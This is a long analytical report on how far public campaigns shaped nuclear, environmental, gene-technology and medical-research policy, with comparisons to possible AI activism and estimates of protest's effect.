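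In his doctoral thesis, *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) compared over 500 opinion surveys with four American arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980. He concluded that support below 50% rarely influences officials, that 60 to 69% can prevail over powerful bureaucratic interests, and that 70 to 79% makes the political system act and deters opponents from challenging the decision. Support for the nuclear freeze, which came just after the period he studied, averaged 72% in five polls in 1983. By his rule the freeze should have won easily, but it didn't. The most likely reason is that, as in Massachusetts, voters who favoured a freeze chose their president on other grounds.

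The White House nevertheless took the movement seriously. Reagan's communications director, David Gergen, later recalled that many officials saw the freeze as a "dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence plans. Maar found an April 1982 memo in which an aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the issue might crowd out "virtually everything other than jobs" and advised against mocking people who held the idea sincerely. The administration instead agreed that nuclear war would be terrible and presented its own policies as the best way to prevent one.

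The Reagan administration used the same approach with *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that nearly 100 million people watched in November 1983. Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". His staff drew up 26 possible responses. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on air straight after the film to argue that it showed why the country should continue Reagan's policies, and a friendly lobby group held 110 press conferences the next morning. Even when a campaign makes a danger vivid to a very large audience, its opponents can use that attention to promote their own policies.

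Historians dispute why Reagan, who had opposed every earlier nuclear arms agreement, later signed one. Wittner credits the movement. Others credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, or Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. The order of events supports a mixed answer. Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution. Gorbachev took power almost three years later, so Soviet change cannot explain the statement. But the agreements came only after Gorbachev arrived, when the American movement was already shrinking.

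The "zero option" shows how protest and a change of Soviet leader could together produce a treaty. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. A State Department official, Richard Burt, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from protesters' banners, according to the History News Network. Stan Riveles, a retired American arms control negotiator, said at an event described in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* that the administration expected the Soviets to refuse, and made the offer to win support for deploying the missiles. Gorbachev accepted very similar terms in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

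Wittner argues that the movement also deserves some credit for Gorbachev's part, since Gorbachev met its leaders and said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups. That may be true, but Gorbachev was courting Western opinion when he said so, and a failing economy gave him ample reason to spend less on weapons.

### The test site in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, between 1949 and 1989. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground tests there. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, then a candidate for the new Soviet parliament, called a public meeting on live television, and thousands of people came. They named their movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet test sites, and collected more than a million signatures. Coal miners threatened to strike. The authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests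 planned for that year and carried out the site's last test in October. On 29 August 1991 Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site.

The date of the closure suggests another explanation. Hardliners had attempted a coup in Moscow ten days earlier, the Soviet state was falling apart, and Nazarbayev had good reason to assert control over Kazakh territory. Gorbachev also disliked testing and had suspended it for a year and a half in the mid-1980s. His loosening of censorship had made the movement possible.

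Neither point explains why testing at Semipalatinsk ended in 1989, when Moscow was still firmly in charge. The Soviet military was still interested in testing, and it exploded another device in October 1990 at Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic site with few people nearby to object. Local opposition is therefore the most plausible reason the tests in Kazakhstan stopped when they did. Stopping them is probably the clearest success of any anti-nuclear movement, and it happened within a year. The protesters lived near the site, could name the harm, and wanted one thing that their government could do alone. The movement was also named for Nevada, where the United States went on testing until September 1992.

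### Nuclear power after three accidents

In the United States, the construction of new reactors began to decline before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, although people often blame the accident and the protests after it for ending construction. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, as construction costs and interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Opponents contributed to those costs through lawsuits and pressure for stricter rules, so one can't completely separate the economic explanation from the political one.

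West Germany's movement was older and better organised. Protesters occupied a planned reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, and the Green Party, which grew partly out of such protests, entered the national parliament in 1983. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the Social Democrats, one of the two largest parties, also turned against nuclear power, but the conservative government kept the reactors running. Germany passed its first phase-out law in 2002, when the Social Democrats and Greens were governing together.

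Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Then came the meltdowns at Fukushima, in Japan, in March 2011. Within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors offline, and about two weeks later her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had led for almost six decades, to a coalition under the Greens. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis. (Whether the closures did more harm than good is a separate argument.)

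Fukushima alone can't explain Germany's decision, since France and Britain kept their reactors after the accident. In Japan, tens of thousands of people protested in 2012 and polls showed majorities against nuclear power, yet the government began restarting reactors in 2015. Germany differed in having a party that had spent thirty years winning votes from the others on this issue. Merkel could therefore expect to lose votes if she ignored public concern, a risk her Japanese counterparts mostly didn't face. The German movement's lasting achievement was probably this party, which continued after the marches ended.

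### Nunn-Lugar, a programme without a movement

As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons spread across what would become several countries. That autumn Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his counterpart in the House, Les Aspin, proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They soon dropped the plan. The United States was coming out of a recession, and voters were hostile to foreign aid.

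Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, had meanwhile studied with colleagues what might happen to the weapons. In November he briefed Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar at a meeting convened by the head of the Carnegie Corporation, a charitable foundation. The two made the case to fellow senators over breakfast, and before the end of the month the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme helped remove the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and later paid to seal tunnels at Semipalatinsk.

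Nobody marched for the programme, and what public pressure there was opposed it, so it shows that a government can pay to reduce a catastrophic risk without public concern driving the decision. It did follow a focusing event, the August coup, which had raised doubts about who controlled the weapons. It was also easy to ask for, because the money came from an existing budget and no powerful American interest had to give anything up. A test ban, by contrast, required the military and the weapons laboratories to accept limits they had opposed for years.

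### Wittner's account and Meyer's

Wittner makes the strongest case that protest changed weapons policy. At the Wilson Center he called public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, "the critical factor" in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons. *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (Wittner, 2009) identifies three waves of protest, in the late 1940s, around 1960 and in the early 1980s, and links each to a new official interest in arms control. This explains why presidents who disliked arms control pursued it. Wittner's account also includes influence that a count of laws would miss. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of the public reaction, especially at home, kept the United States from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. By then few Americans named nuclear war as a leading problem. Leaders were responding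 to the anger they expected, so public opinion could influence them even without protests at the time.

The account is weaker on timing. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, during what Boyer calls a period of nuclear apathy. Wittner treats these agreements as results of the wave that ended around 1963. But if a treaty can be credited to a movement that faded nine years earlier, few treaties could count against the theory. David Patterson, a historian who commented on Wittner's talk, accepted that the movement had influence but saw it as one of several important factors. Riveles added that officials had wide freedom to act and worked hard to shape public opinion themselves.

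Meyer credits movements with less influence than Wittner does, describing them as episodic and their efforts as having worked "sometimes, somewhat, for a while". He argues that movements grow when experts and politicians disagree and the losing side seeks public support, and shrink when the government appears to be dealing with the problem, even if it has conceded far less than they demanded. This fits the collapse of the test ban movement after 1963 and the decline of the freeze movement after Reagan changed his language. It also gives a reason to doubt that Wittner's correlation between protest and policy is causal, because a split among officials could produce both.

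Meyer's account doesn't fit Germany well, where a movement became a permanent part of party politics and eventually got nearly everything it wanted. The account is also hard to disprove, because Meyer counts any shift in the direction activists favour as influence, even a missile programme that goes ahead more slowly, and allows the effect to arrive "eventually". He suggests looking for policy changes that nobody can explain without the movement. This test is sensible, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

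Meyer offers the better explanation of Nunn-Lugar. He describes mass mobilisation as slow, uncertain, and attractive only when every other route seems blocked. Carter did not need it because two senators with the power to act were willing to listen.

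## How much did public pressure matter for laws on pollution, ozone, climate and gene technology?

Private companies sold many of the products behind the alarms over pollution, ozone, climate and gene technology, so a worried public could put pressure on manufacturers and shops as well as on governments. People could stop buying spray cans and genetically modified food, an option they didn't have with nuclear weapons. AI is also mostly a commercial product, so in that respect it is closer to these cases than to nuclear weapons. The time from an early warning to the main rules ranged from about three years to several decades.

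| Case | Early warning | Widespread concern | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pollution | 1962 | 1969–1970 | 1969–1973 |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1975, in the US | US aerosol ban 1978, treaty 1987 |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | 1980s | 1996–1999 | Moratorium by 1999 |
| Climate change in Britain | Late 1980s | In waves since then | 2008 and 2019 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976, in a few places | US guidelines 1976 |

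### American pollution laws

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 bestseller about DDT and other pesticides, made many Americans aware that synthetic chemicals were spreading through the environment. Pollution took several more years to become a political priority. In 1965 Gallup showed people a list of ten national problems and asked which three deserved the most government attention. According to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, 17% chose air and water pollution that year, and 53% did in late April 1970.

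The Santa Barbara oil spill is the usual explanation for the change, but it evidently didn't make pollution a leading public concern on its own. After a well blew out off the California coast on 28 January 1969, television viewers across the country saw birds dying on tarred beaches. John Whitaker, who advised President Nixon on the environment, later compared the spill to a match thrown into a gasoline tank. But Distillations' *Richard Nixon and the Rise of American Environmentalism* (2017) also cites a May 1969 poll in which only 1% of Americans named pollution or ecology as one of the country's most important problems. The figure reached 25% two years later, when several of the main laws were already in force, and some of that rise may have come from politicians talking about pollution so much.

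Nixon signed a law protecting endangered species in December 1969. On 1 January 1970 he signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of large projects. Some 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day that April, after both laws were signed, so it can't be the reason for either. That December Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and signed the Clean Air Act. Congress passed a major water pollution law over his veto in 1972 and a stronger Endangered Species Act in 1973.

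Nixon did not care much about pollution. He once told an aide, "In a flat choice between smoke and jobs, we're for jobs." But he had won the 1968 election narrowly and expected to face Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading Democrat on pollution, in 1972. His staff showed him polls and warned that ignoring the issue was politically dangerous. In *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, Daniels, Follett and Davis describe a theory that Nixon and Muskie were caught in a "politicians' dilemma", in which each tried to outdo the other and the result was stricter than either wanted. They also show that a small group, most of whom were not environmentalists, worked out many of the act's most important provisions behind closed doors. Public concern made politicians compete over the issue but did not determine what went into the bill.

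Ahlers (2015), in *Origins of the Clean Air Act*, disputes the idea that 1970 was a turning point. Federal laws passed between 1955 and 1967 had already introduced air quality standards, control regions and state plans for meeting the standards. For most of that time, pollution ranked low among public priorities. Ahlers accepts, though, that the events of 1970 helped motivate the new act, which went much further than its predecessors. It moved the power to set air quality standards from the states to the EPA and ordered carmakers to cut certain emissions by 90% within about five years, using technology that didn't yet exist. Without the environmental movement, Congress would probably have kept regulating air pollution, but more slowly and less strictly.

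Another explanation hardly involves public opinion. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* argues that older industrial states, which were already moving towards regulation, gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on cleaner, less developed states. That could explain why so many members of Congress supported the standards, but not why they did so in 1970.

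At a meeting that year Nixon told environmental leaders, "Your fad is going right now. Get what you can." He was right that public attention would fade. By 1977 few Americans named pollution when pollsters asked an open question about the biggest problems. But people were still concerned when asked about it directly, and the share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, according to Resources. By then the EPA and its legal deadlines also existed, though these did not fully protect the laws. After the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, the administration pushed to delay the car emission rules.

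### Spray cans and the ozone treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Companies used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the two scientists worked with an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), and used a press conference to call for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays.

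Consumers and companies acted before the federal government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large firms followed. Federal agencies ordered an end to non-essential aerosol uses in March 1978. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched by then. That seems too strong, because EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, or roughly 41%. That was still a large drop in four years without a national ban, and it left the companies with less reason to fight one. The alternatives were also cheap, and some worked about as well, such as deodorants with a pump instead of a propellant gas.

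Public concern about CFCs in spray cans did not extend to refrigerators. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe how public and media interest faded once CFCs were out of aerosols. The EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, helped set up a lobby group to oppose them. The group was hardly needed, because new scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the Reagan administration had little interest in regulation. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses of CFCs had more than offset the fall in aerosol use.

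Next, in March 1985, 34 countries agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research, but they did not limit CFCs. In May, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The Vienna agreement came before this discovery, although AI Impacts lists it among the results. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by about the end of the century. Governments have tightened it many times since.

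The ozone treaty doesn't look much like a response to mass pressure. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites a poll taken a few months after the signing, in which Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth of 28 environmental problems and fewer than half expressed serious concern. The Senate then ratified the treaty unanimously, as former American diplomat Benedick (2005) recalled in testimony to senators. An article on the environmental news site Dialogue Earth adds that the public was no more worried about ozone in the late 1980s than it has been about climate change for at least a decade. The opinion data are thin, and a problem ranked fourteenth can still worry tens of millions of people, but the data are enough to show that a strong treaty doesn't require an issue to be a top public priority.

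DuPont's change of position mattered more. In June 1986 two of its scientists began reviewing the evidence. They concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer, and in September the company publicly supported international limits. It also had a commercial reason to support them. CFCs were no longer very profitable, partly because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not pay that while the old chemicals were available, so the company needed governments to restrict them. Maxwell and Briscoe call its decision the critical moment in the controversy. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, similarly credits DuPont and its British rival ICI with an important part in shaping governments' negotiating positions. Within the American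 government, scientists advising the EPA and the State Department pushed for a strong treaty.

Public pressure still had an indirect effect. The consumer reaction of the 1970s had made CFCs less profitable, and industry representatives believed in 1986 that strict American regulation was coming unless they acted. That threat came partly from the NRDC's lawsuit against the EPA, a clear case of insider advocacy. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, also suggests that a Friends of the Earth boycott persuaded the British aerosol industry to stop opposing regulation, which made it easier for governments to tighten the treaty in 1990. Harrison is unsure, because companies' commercial interests were changing at the same time.

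### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Green parties and environmental groups began questioning the safety of genetically modified (GM) organisms in the 1980s, when most Europeans didn't know what they were. In 1990, the European Community adopted rules requiring official approval before anyone could release or sell a GM organism. These rules are a small example of a law passed without much public concern, and they later gave opponents of GM crops an approval process they could block.

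Public opinion turned against GM food quickly after 1996. That March, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. GM soya began arriving from the United States the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists presented Dolly, a cloned sheep. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. The cattle disease and the sheep were unrelated to GM crops, but British officials had spent years telling people that beef was safe, so people put little trust in their assurances about GM food.

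Several governments banned GM crops that European regulators had already approved. Campaigners also targeted supermarkets, and between March 1998 and the spring of 1999 the major British chains removed GM ingredients from their own products. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new approvals until Europe had stricter rules. No law imposed a moratorium, but new approvals stopped for several years. Europe now grows about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. (It still imports GM products, including a great deal of animal feed.)

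This is the best case for activism among the five, since officials and companies had been moving in the opposite direction. The protests were small, but they were probably effective because so many other people had the power to refuse. A supermarket lost almost nothing by dropping an ingredient that gave shoppers no obvious benefit, and a minority of governments could hold up approvals for the whole of Europe. Green parties were also in the governing coalitions of France and Germany. It is harder to say how much the campaigners added to the effect of mad cow disease, because the protests, the hostile press coverage and the change in opinion all came at once.

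### Britain's net zero target

Climate change has been well known since the late 1980s, but for most of that time the laws on it were weak. The 1992 United Nations climate convention contained no binding cuts. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries, and in 2010 it failed to pass a major climate bill that the House of Representatives had approved. *A Positive Political Economic Theory* argues that the US failed to act because most states would lose from such a law in the short and medium term. Britain, by contrast, passed the Climate Change Act of 2008, which Friends of the Earth had campaigned for and which required an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050.

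Extinction Rebellion, a protest group founded in Britain in 2018, wanted the country to reach net zero by 2025, emitting no more greenhouse gas than it removed. In April 2019 its members blocked several sites in central London for more than a week, and police made over 1,000 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. The next day the Committee on Climate Change, which advises the government, recommended a net zero target for 2050, and the target was law by the end of June. Harrison concludes that the protests probably brought the target forward by one to three years and led local authorities to move their own targets from 2050 to 2030.

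The timing is weaker evidence of the protesters' influence than it first appears. The government had asked the committee for advice in mid-October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's first large demonstration. The request followed the Paris climate agreement of 2015 and a new United Nations scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. The committee also found that net zero would cost no more than Parliament had expected to pay for the 80% target, because technology had become cheaper. Theresa May, the prime minister, was about to leave office and had few other achievements to point to.

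The protests plausibly still made the government act faster. It could have ignored its advisers or spent a year consulting, and it was in the middle of a crisis over leaving the European Union, yet it acted within weeks. The protests had little effect on the target itself, since the committee chose the date and Parliament never came close to adopting 2025.

### Scientists and recombinant DNA

In 1973 American researchers showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference that June worried that it might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and they published a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to look into it. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked researchers around the world to put off the riskiest experiments. In February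 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their safety precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

Scientists got national rules on gene technology without public pressure, and most of the public heard about the risk afterwards, if at all. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings on a laboratory that Harvard planned to build, and it halted the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them. Public concern led to a local ordinance in Cambridge. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in the two years after the hearings but passed none, partly because biologists lobbied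 against them.

The case shows that a government can restrict a technology before it has hurt anyone and before voters demand it. But this restriction was easy to impose because the guidelines bound only researchers who took federal money, most experiments could go ahead after a delay, and there was hardly an industry to object (Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was founded in 1976). Some of the scientists also hoped to avoid stricter rules written by outsiders. The public reaction that people in charge expected may have mattered even when there was little visible reaction, as with American restraint over nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

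### Harrison's estimates for AI activism

Harrison has tried to quantify cases like these to judge what protests against AI might achieve. Harrison looked for technologies that resembled AI both in what drove their development, such as commercial profit and military value, and in why people wanted to stop them, including whether they feared a catastrophe and whether an accident had already shown the danger. The cases also had to be ones where protests, defined broadly enough to include open letters and other public advocacy, might have had some influence.

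The estimates are counterfactual effects, in percentage points. The study also covers two cancelled experiments in geoengineering.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| UK climate policy changes, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift on nuclear weapons | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear power phase-out | 10–30 |
| National CFC bans, late 1970s | 5–25 |
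| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden ending its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter ozone rules from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison says openly that these are one person's judgements after two to four hours of reading on each case, and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The GM figure is better supported because Harrison studied that case separately and at length. The order of the list is mostly plausible. The figure for Britain looks too high given what the government had started before the protests, and it also depends on the deadline. If Extinction Rebellion brought the target forward by two years, it made a large difference to the chance of a law by June 2019 and perhaps none to the chance of one by 2022.

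The first version of the study wrongly defined the effect of protest as 100% minus the chance that the restriction would have happened anyway. Harrison corrected the definition after Jobst Heitzig, a commenter, pointed out that it assumes the protests made the restriction certain. If a ban had a 50% chance without protests and an 80% chance with them, the correct effect would be 30 percentage points, but the original definition gives 50.

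The choice of cases is a bigger problem, and more reading would not fix it. Like much of the academic research on movements, the table omits failures and includes only outcomes in which somebody restrained a technology. Harrison also set aside cases where protest seemed unimportant, so recombinant DNA could not have qualified, even though it is the kind of case that counts against the claim that public concern is necessary.

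### How far the cases resemble AI

Public concern affected when governments acted, and sometimes how strictly, more than it affected what the rules said. Where it helped, officials or companies usually had something ready to adopt, such as Muskie's draft bill, a pump for a deodorant bottle or the committee's report on net zero. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some AI safety activists want to build broad public appeal, as the climate movement did, while others disagree. The climate movement is a discouraging model in one respect, because the public was widely aware of climate change for decades before governments passed many laws to address it.

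The forces driving AI are stronger than in most of these cases. A few very large companies build frontier models, much as a few chemical companies made CFCs, but governments see AI as a source of national power, and they did not see CFCs that way. Harrison accepts that AI is more strategically important than any of the study's examples. Scientists restrained recombinant DNA while it was still a university technology, and Harrison suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still dominated the research.

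Some harms from AI are visible, but the one that most worries safety campaigners, loss of control over an advanced system, can't be seen in advance. People could see smog and oil-covered birds, and satellite images made the ozone hole look like an actual hole. A movement can win without demonstrated harm, as the one against GM crops did, but that one drew on distrust from a different scandal. Waiting for a disaster is also risky. Michael Dello, another commenter on Harrison's study, noted that people used CFCs, fossil fuels and GM crops before they tried to restrict them, and that with sufficiently advanced AI, restricting it only after it is in use might be too late.

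How much people must give up probably matters most. Companies could replace CFCs, and DuPont expected to profit from doing so. European shoppers gave up almost nothing by avoiding GM food, and Britain's climate target put most of the cost decades away. Harrison notes that frontier AI models have no obvious substitute, so their makers have no similar reason to support a phase-out. The comparison is less discouraging for modest rules, such as requiring companies to test their models and report the results. Companies could still sell the models, so such a requirement is more like the recombinant DNA guidelines. A long halt to frontier development, like climate policy, would require companies and governments to give up something they value highly, and even decades of public concern about the climate have often not been enough to make them do so.

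## Does public campaigning bring money to research on a risk?

Funding research is a much smaller commitment for governments and companies than a ban, and the scientists who get the grants have a reason to ask for more. Public campaigns might therefore be better at raising research budgets than at changing laws. The best evidence comes from medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) divides its money among hundreds of diseases. Researchers can compare what it spends on diseases with well-organised patients and on those with almost nobody to speak for them.

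### Fifty-three diseases

*Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (Best, 2012) covers 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best measured the strength of advocacy for each disease using tax records of disease non-profits and the number of congressional hearings at which advocates testified, then compared these with deaths from the disease and federal spending on it (Thomas, 2012, *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*). The number of large disease non-profits grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003.

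Diseases with strong organisations received millions of dollars more than the others. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reports that for every $1,000 advocates spent on lobbying, the government spent $25,000 more on research into that disease the next year. That return is so high that lobbying probably doesn't explain all of it, since groups may lobby hardest when they can see that money is coming. But Best told Healio in *Patient-led advocacy changed distribution of medical research funding* (2012) that members of Congress view disease advocates more favourably than most lobbyists because they don't profit from the research money.

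Advocacy also changed how officials justified the budget. In 1984 Rose Kushner, a breast cancer campaigner, complained that NIH was spending about $11,000 on research per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds*. Other groups began comparing "dollars per death", and Congress pressed NIH to match its spending to mortality. NIH officials preferred to fund the most promising science. Best found that the link between deaths and funding grew stronger over the period, but funding is still only loosely tied to broader measures of illness. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) cites an analysis in which years of healthy life lost explained only 39% of the differences in 1996 funding. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research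 funding and disease* found in 2024 that the relationship remained weak.

Once Congress thought of patients as the people who benefited from research, funding depended partly on whether they seemed to deserve help. Funding for lung and liver cancer, which people associate with smoking and drinking, grew less than the number of deaths would predict. Funding for cervical cancer and sickle cell anaemia, which mainly affect women and Black Americans respectively, also lagged. Pancreatic cancer has a different problem, because many patients die before they have time to campaign. The problem is even worse for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, because it has no victims who could campaign for research.

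The Los Angeles Times describes this as a zero-sum contest, but *Common Enemies* (Best, 2019) argues that the NIH budget would have been smaller without the campaigns, and *Budget Battles* (Best, 2019) found that campaigns did best when the whole budget was growing. When the budget grows, a disease can receive more money even as its share falls. Suppose NIH spends $50 million on each of two diseases, and a campaign for the first persuades Congress to raise the total, so that the first now gets $90 million and the second $60 million. The second disease's share has fallen from 50% to 40%, but it has gained $10 million. It is hard to test whether this is what happened, because Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, and almost any campaign would have looked effective in those years.

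### From a lobbyist to a laboratory

In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) traced how lobbying affects research budgets, using data on 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. Few people have heard of most of these diseases, so lobbying for them is mostly insider advocacy, even when the lobbying groups raise their money from the public.

The first step is a "soft earmark", a passage in the report accompanying a spending bill that urges NIH to support research on a particular disease. It has no legal force, but NIH depends on the members of Congress who write these reports for its funding, as Deepak Hegde said in an interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014). NIH tends to respond with a public call for research proposals on that disease.

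Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself in other years, so a disease's constant popularity could not explain the result. After a year of heavier lobbying for a disease, Congress wrote more soft earmarks for it. After more earmarks, NIH awarded more through targeted calls. The estimated effect on these targeted grants was over three times the effect on projects that scientists proposed themselves, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With earmarks held constant, lobbying had no detectable effect on grants, which suggests that advocates influenced Congress but had little direct influence on NIH.

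Lobbying had a modest total effect, which NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* estimates at 3 to 15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. Targeted grants make up less than a third of all NIH grants, and lobbyists seem largely unable to influence the rest.

Lobbying was more closely tied to funding when the science was promising. In 1999, for example, researchers found the gene behind Rett syndrome, a severe neurological disorder that mostly affects girls, and the number of papers published on the disorder each year rose from 52 to 122 within two years. A call for proposals is of little use unless scientists have good ones to submit, and after a discovery many do. Lobbyists can also tell members of Congress about discoveries they would otherwise miss. Hegde and Sampat therefore doubt that lobbying necessarily distorts research.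 A simpler possibility is that a breakthrough both attracts money and encourages advocates, in which case some of the money would have come without lobbying.

### Ann Landers and the National Cancer Act

American medical research grew enormously before most of these groups existed. *John Edward Fogarty* describes how two members of Congress, Fogarty and Senator Lister Hill, built up the NIH budget from $37 million in 1949 to $1.24 billion in 1967. The public also funded research directly. By the mid-1950s, 70% of urban Americans had donated to the fight against polio, and their money funded the first successful vaccine. But Mary Lasker, a wealthy philanthropist who campaigned for medical research, thought the government was a much better source. In The Cancer Letter's *Mary Lasker* (2021), a friend recalled that Lasker used to say one day of getting money from the government was worth more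 than ten years of collecting door to door.

Lasker was the main force behind the National Cancer Act of 1971. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) attributes the act to "a small but powerful elite" of private citizens. In December 1969 her committee bought a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." She then helped persuade a Senate committee to appoint a panel of experts and supporters, whose report in December 1970 called for an independent cancer agency and far more money. Hardly any newspapers covered the hearing, but in January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million for cancer research, partly because Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in the 1972 election, had taken up the issue.

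Most medical scientists welcomed the money but opposed a separate agency, and by March 1971 their letters were turning senators against the bill. Lasker called Ann Landers, whose advice column ran in 740 newspapers, and on 20 April Landers asked readers to write to their senators. Estimates of the response range from 250,000 letters to a million. Senator Alan Cranston of California received 60,000 in five weeks. Republicans who opposed the bill worried about appearing "in favor of cancer". On 11 May Nixon proposed his own version, which kept cancer research inside NIH but gave it a separate budget. The Senate passed it 79 to 1.

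Lasker later said, in an interview published in Columbia University Libraries' *Mary Lasker* (2006), that her side could never have managed without the column. That is plausible for the bill, but not for the $100 million, which Nixon had requested three months before the column appeared. The letter writers also didn't get the independent agency they asked for. But their letters probably made it harder for politicians to resist later increases. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from $233 million in 1971 to $815 million in 1977, more than doubling after inflation.

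Many people had expected a cure by 1976. KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* recounts that critics called the effort "a medical Vietnam" when death rates kept rising. The death rate has since fallen by about a third from its 1991 peak, but campaigners who had promised results in five years could not credibly ask the public to wait that long.

### AIDS research before and after ACT UP

AIDS seems at first to be the clearest case of protest winning money for research. NIH spending on the disease rose more than 200-fold in eight years, and AIDS activists were among the most visible protesters in the country. The budget figures come from *AIDS Research at the NIH* (1992), by Gonsalves and Harrington, who were two of those activists.

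| Fiscal year | NIH spending on AIDS | Around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $3 million | Doctors had first described the disease in June 1981 |
| 1984 | $44 million | Scientists had identified the virus |
| 1986 | $135 million | The actor Rock Hudson died of AIDS in October 1985 |
| 1987 | $261 million | ACT UP, the best-known protest group, formed in March 1987 |
| 1988 | $473 million | |
| 1990 | $744 million | ACT UP demonstrated at NIH in May 1990 |
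| 1992 | $841 million | |

The American fiscal year begins in October, so Congress had approved the 1987 budget before ACT UP existed. The group may have contributed to the large increases over the next few years, but it can't have started the growth. Its demonstration at NIH came just before growth slowed to 7.6% in 1991 and 5.2% in 1992.

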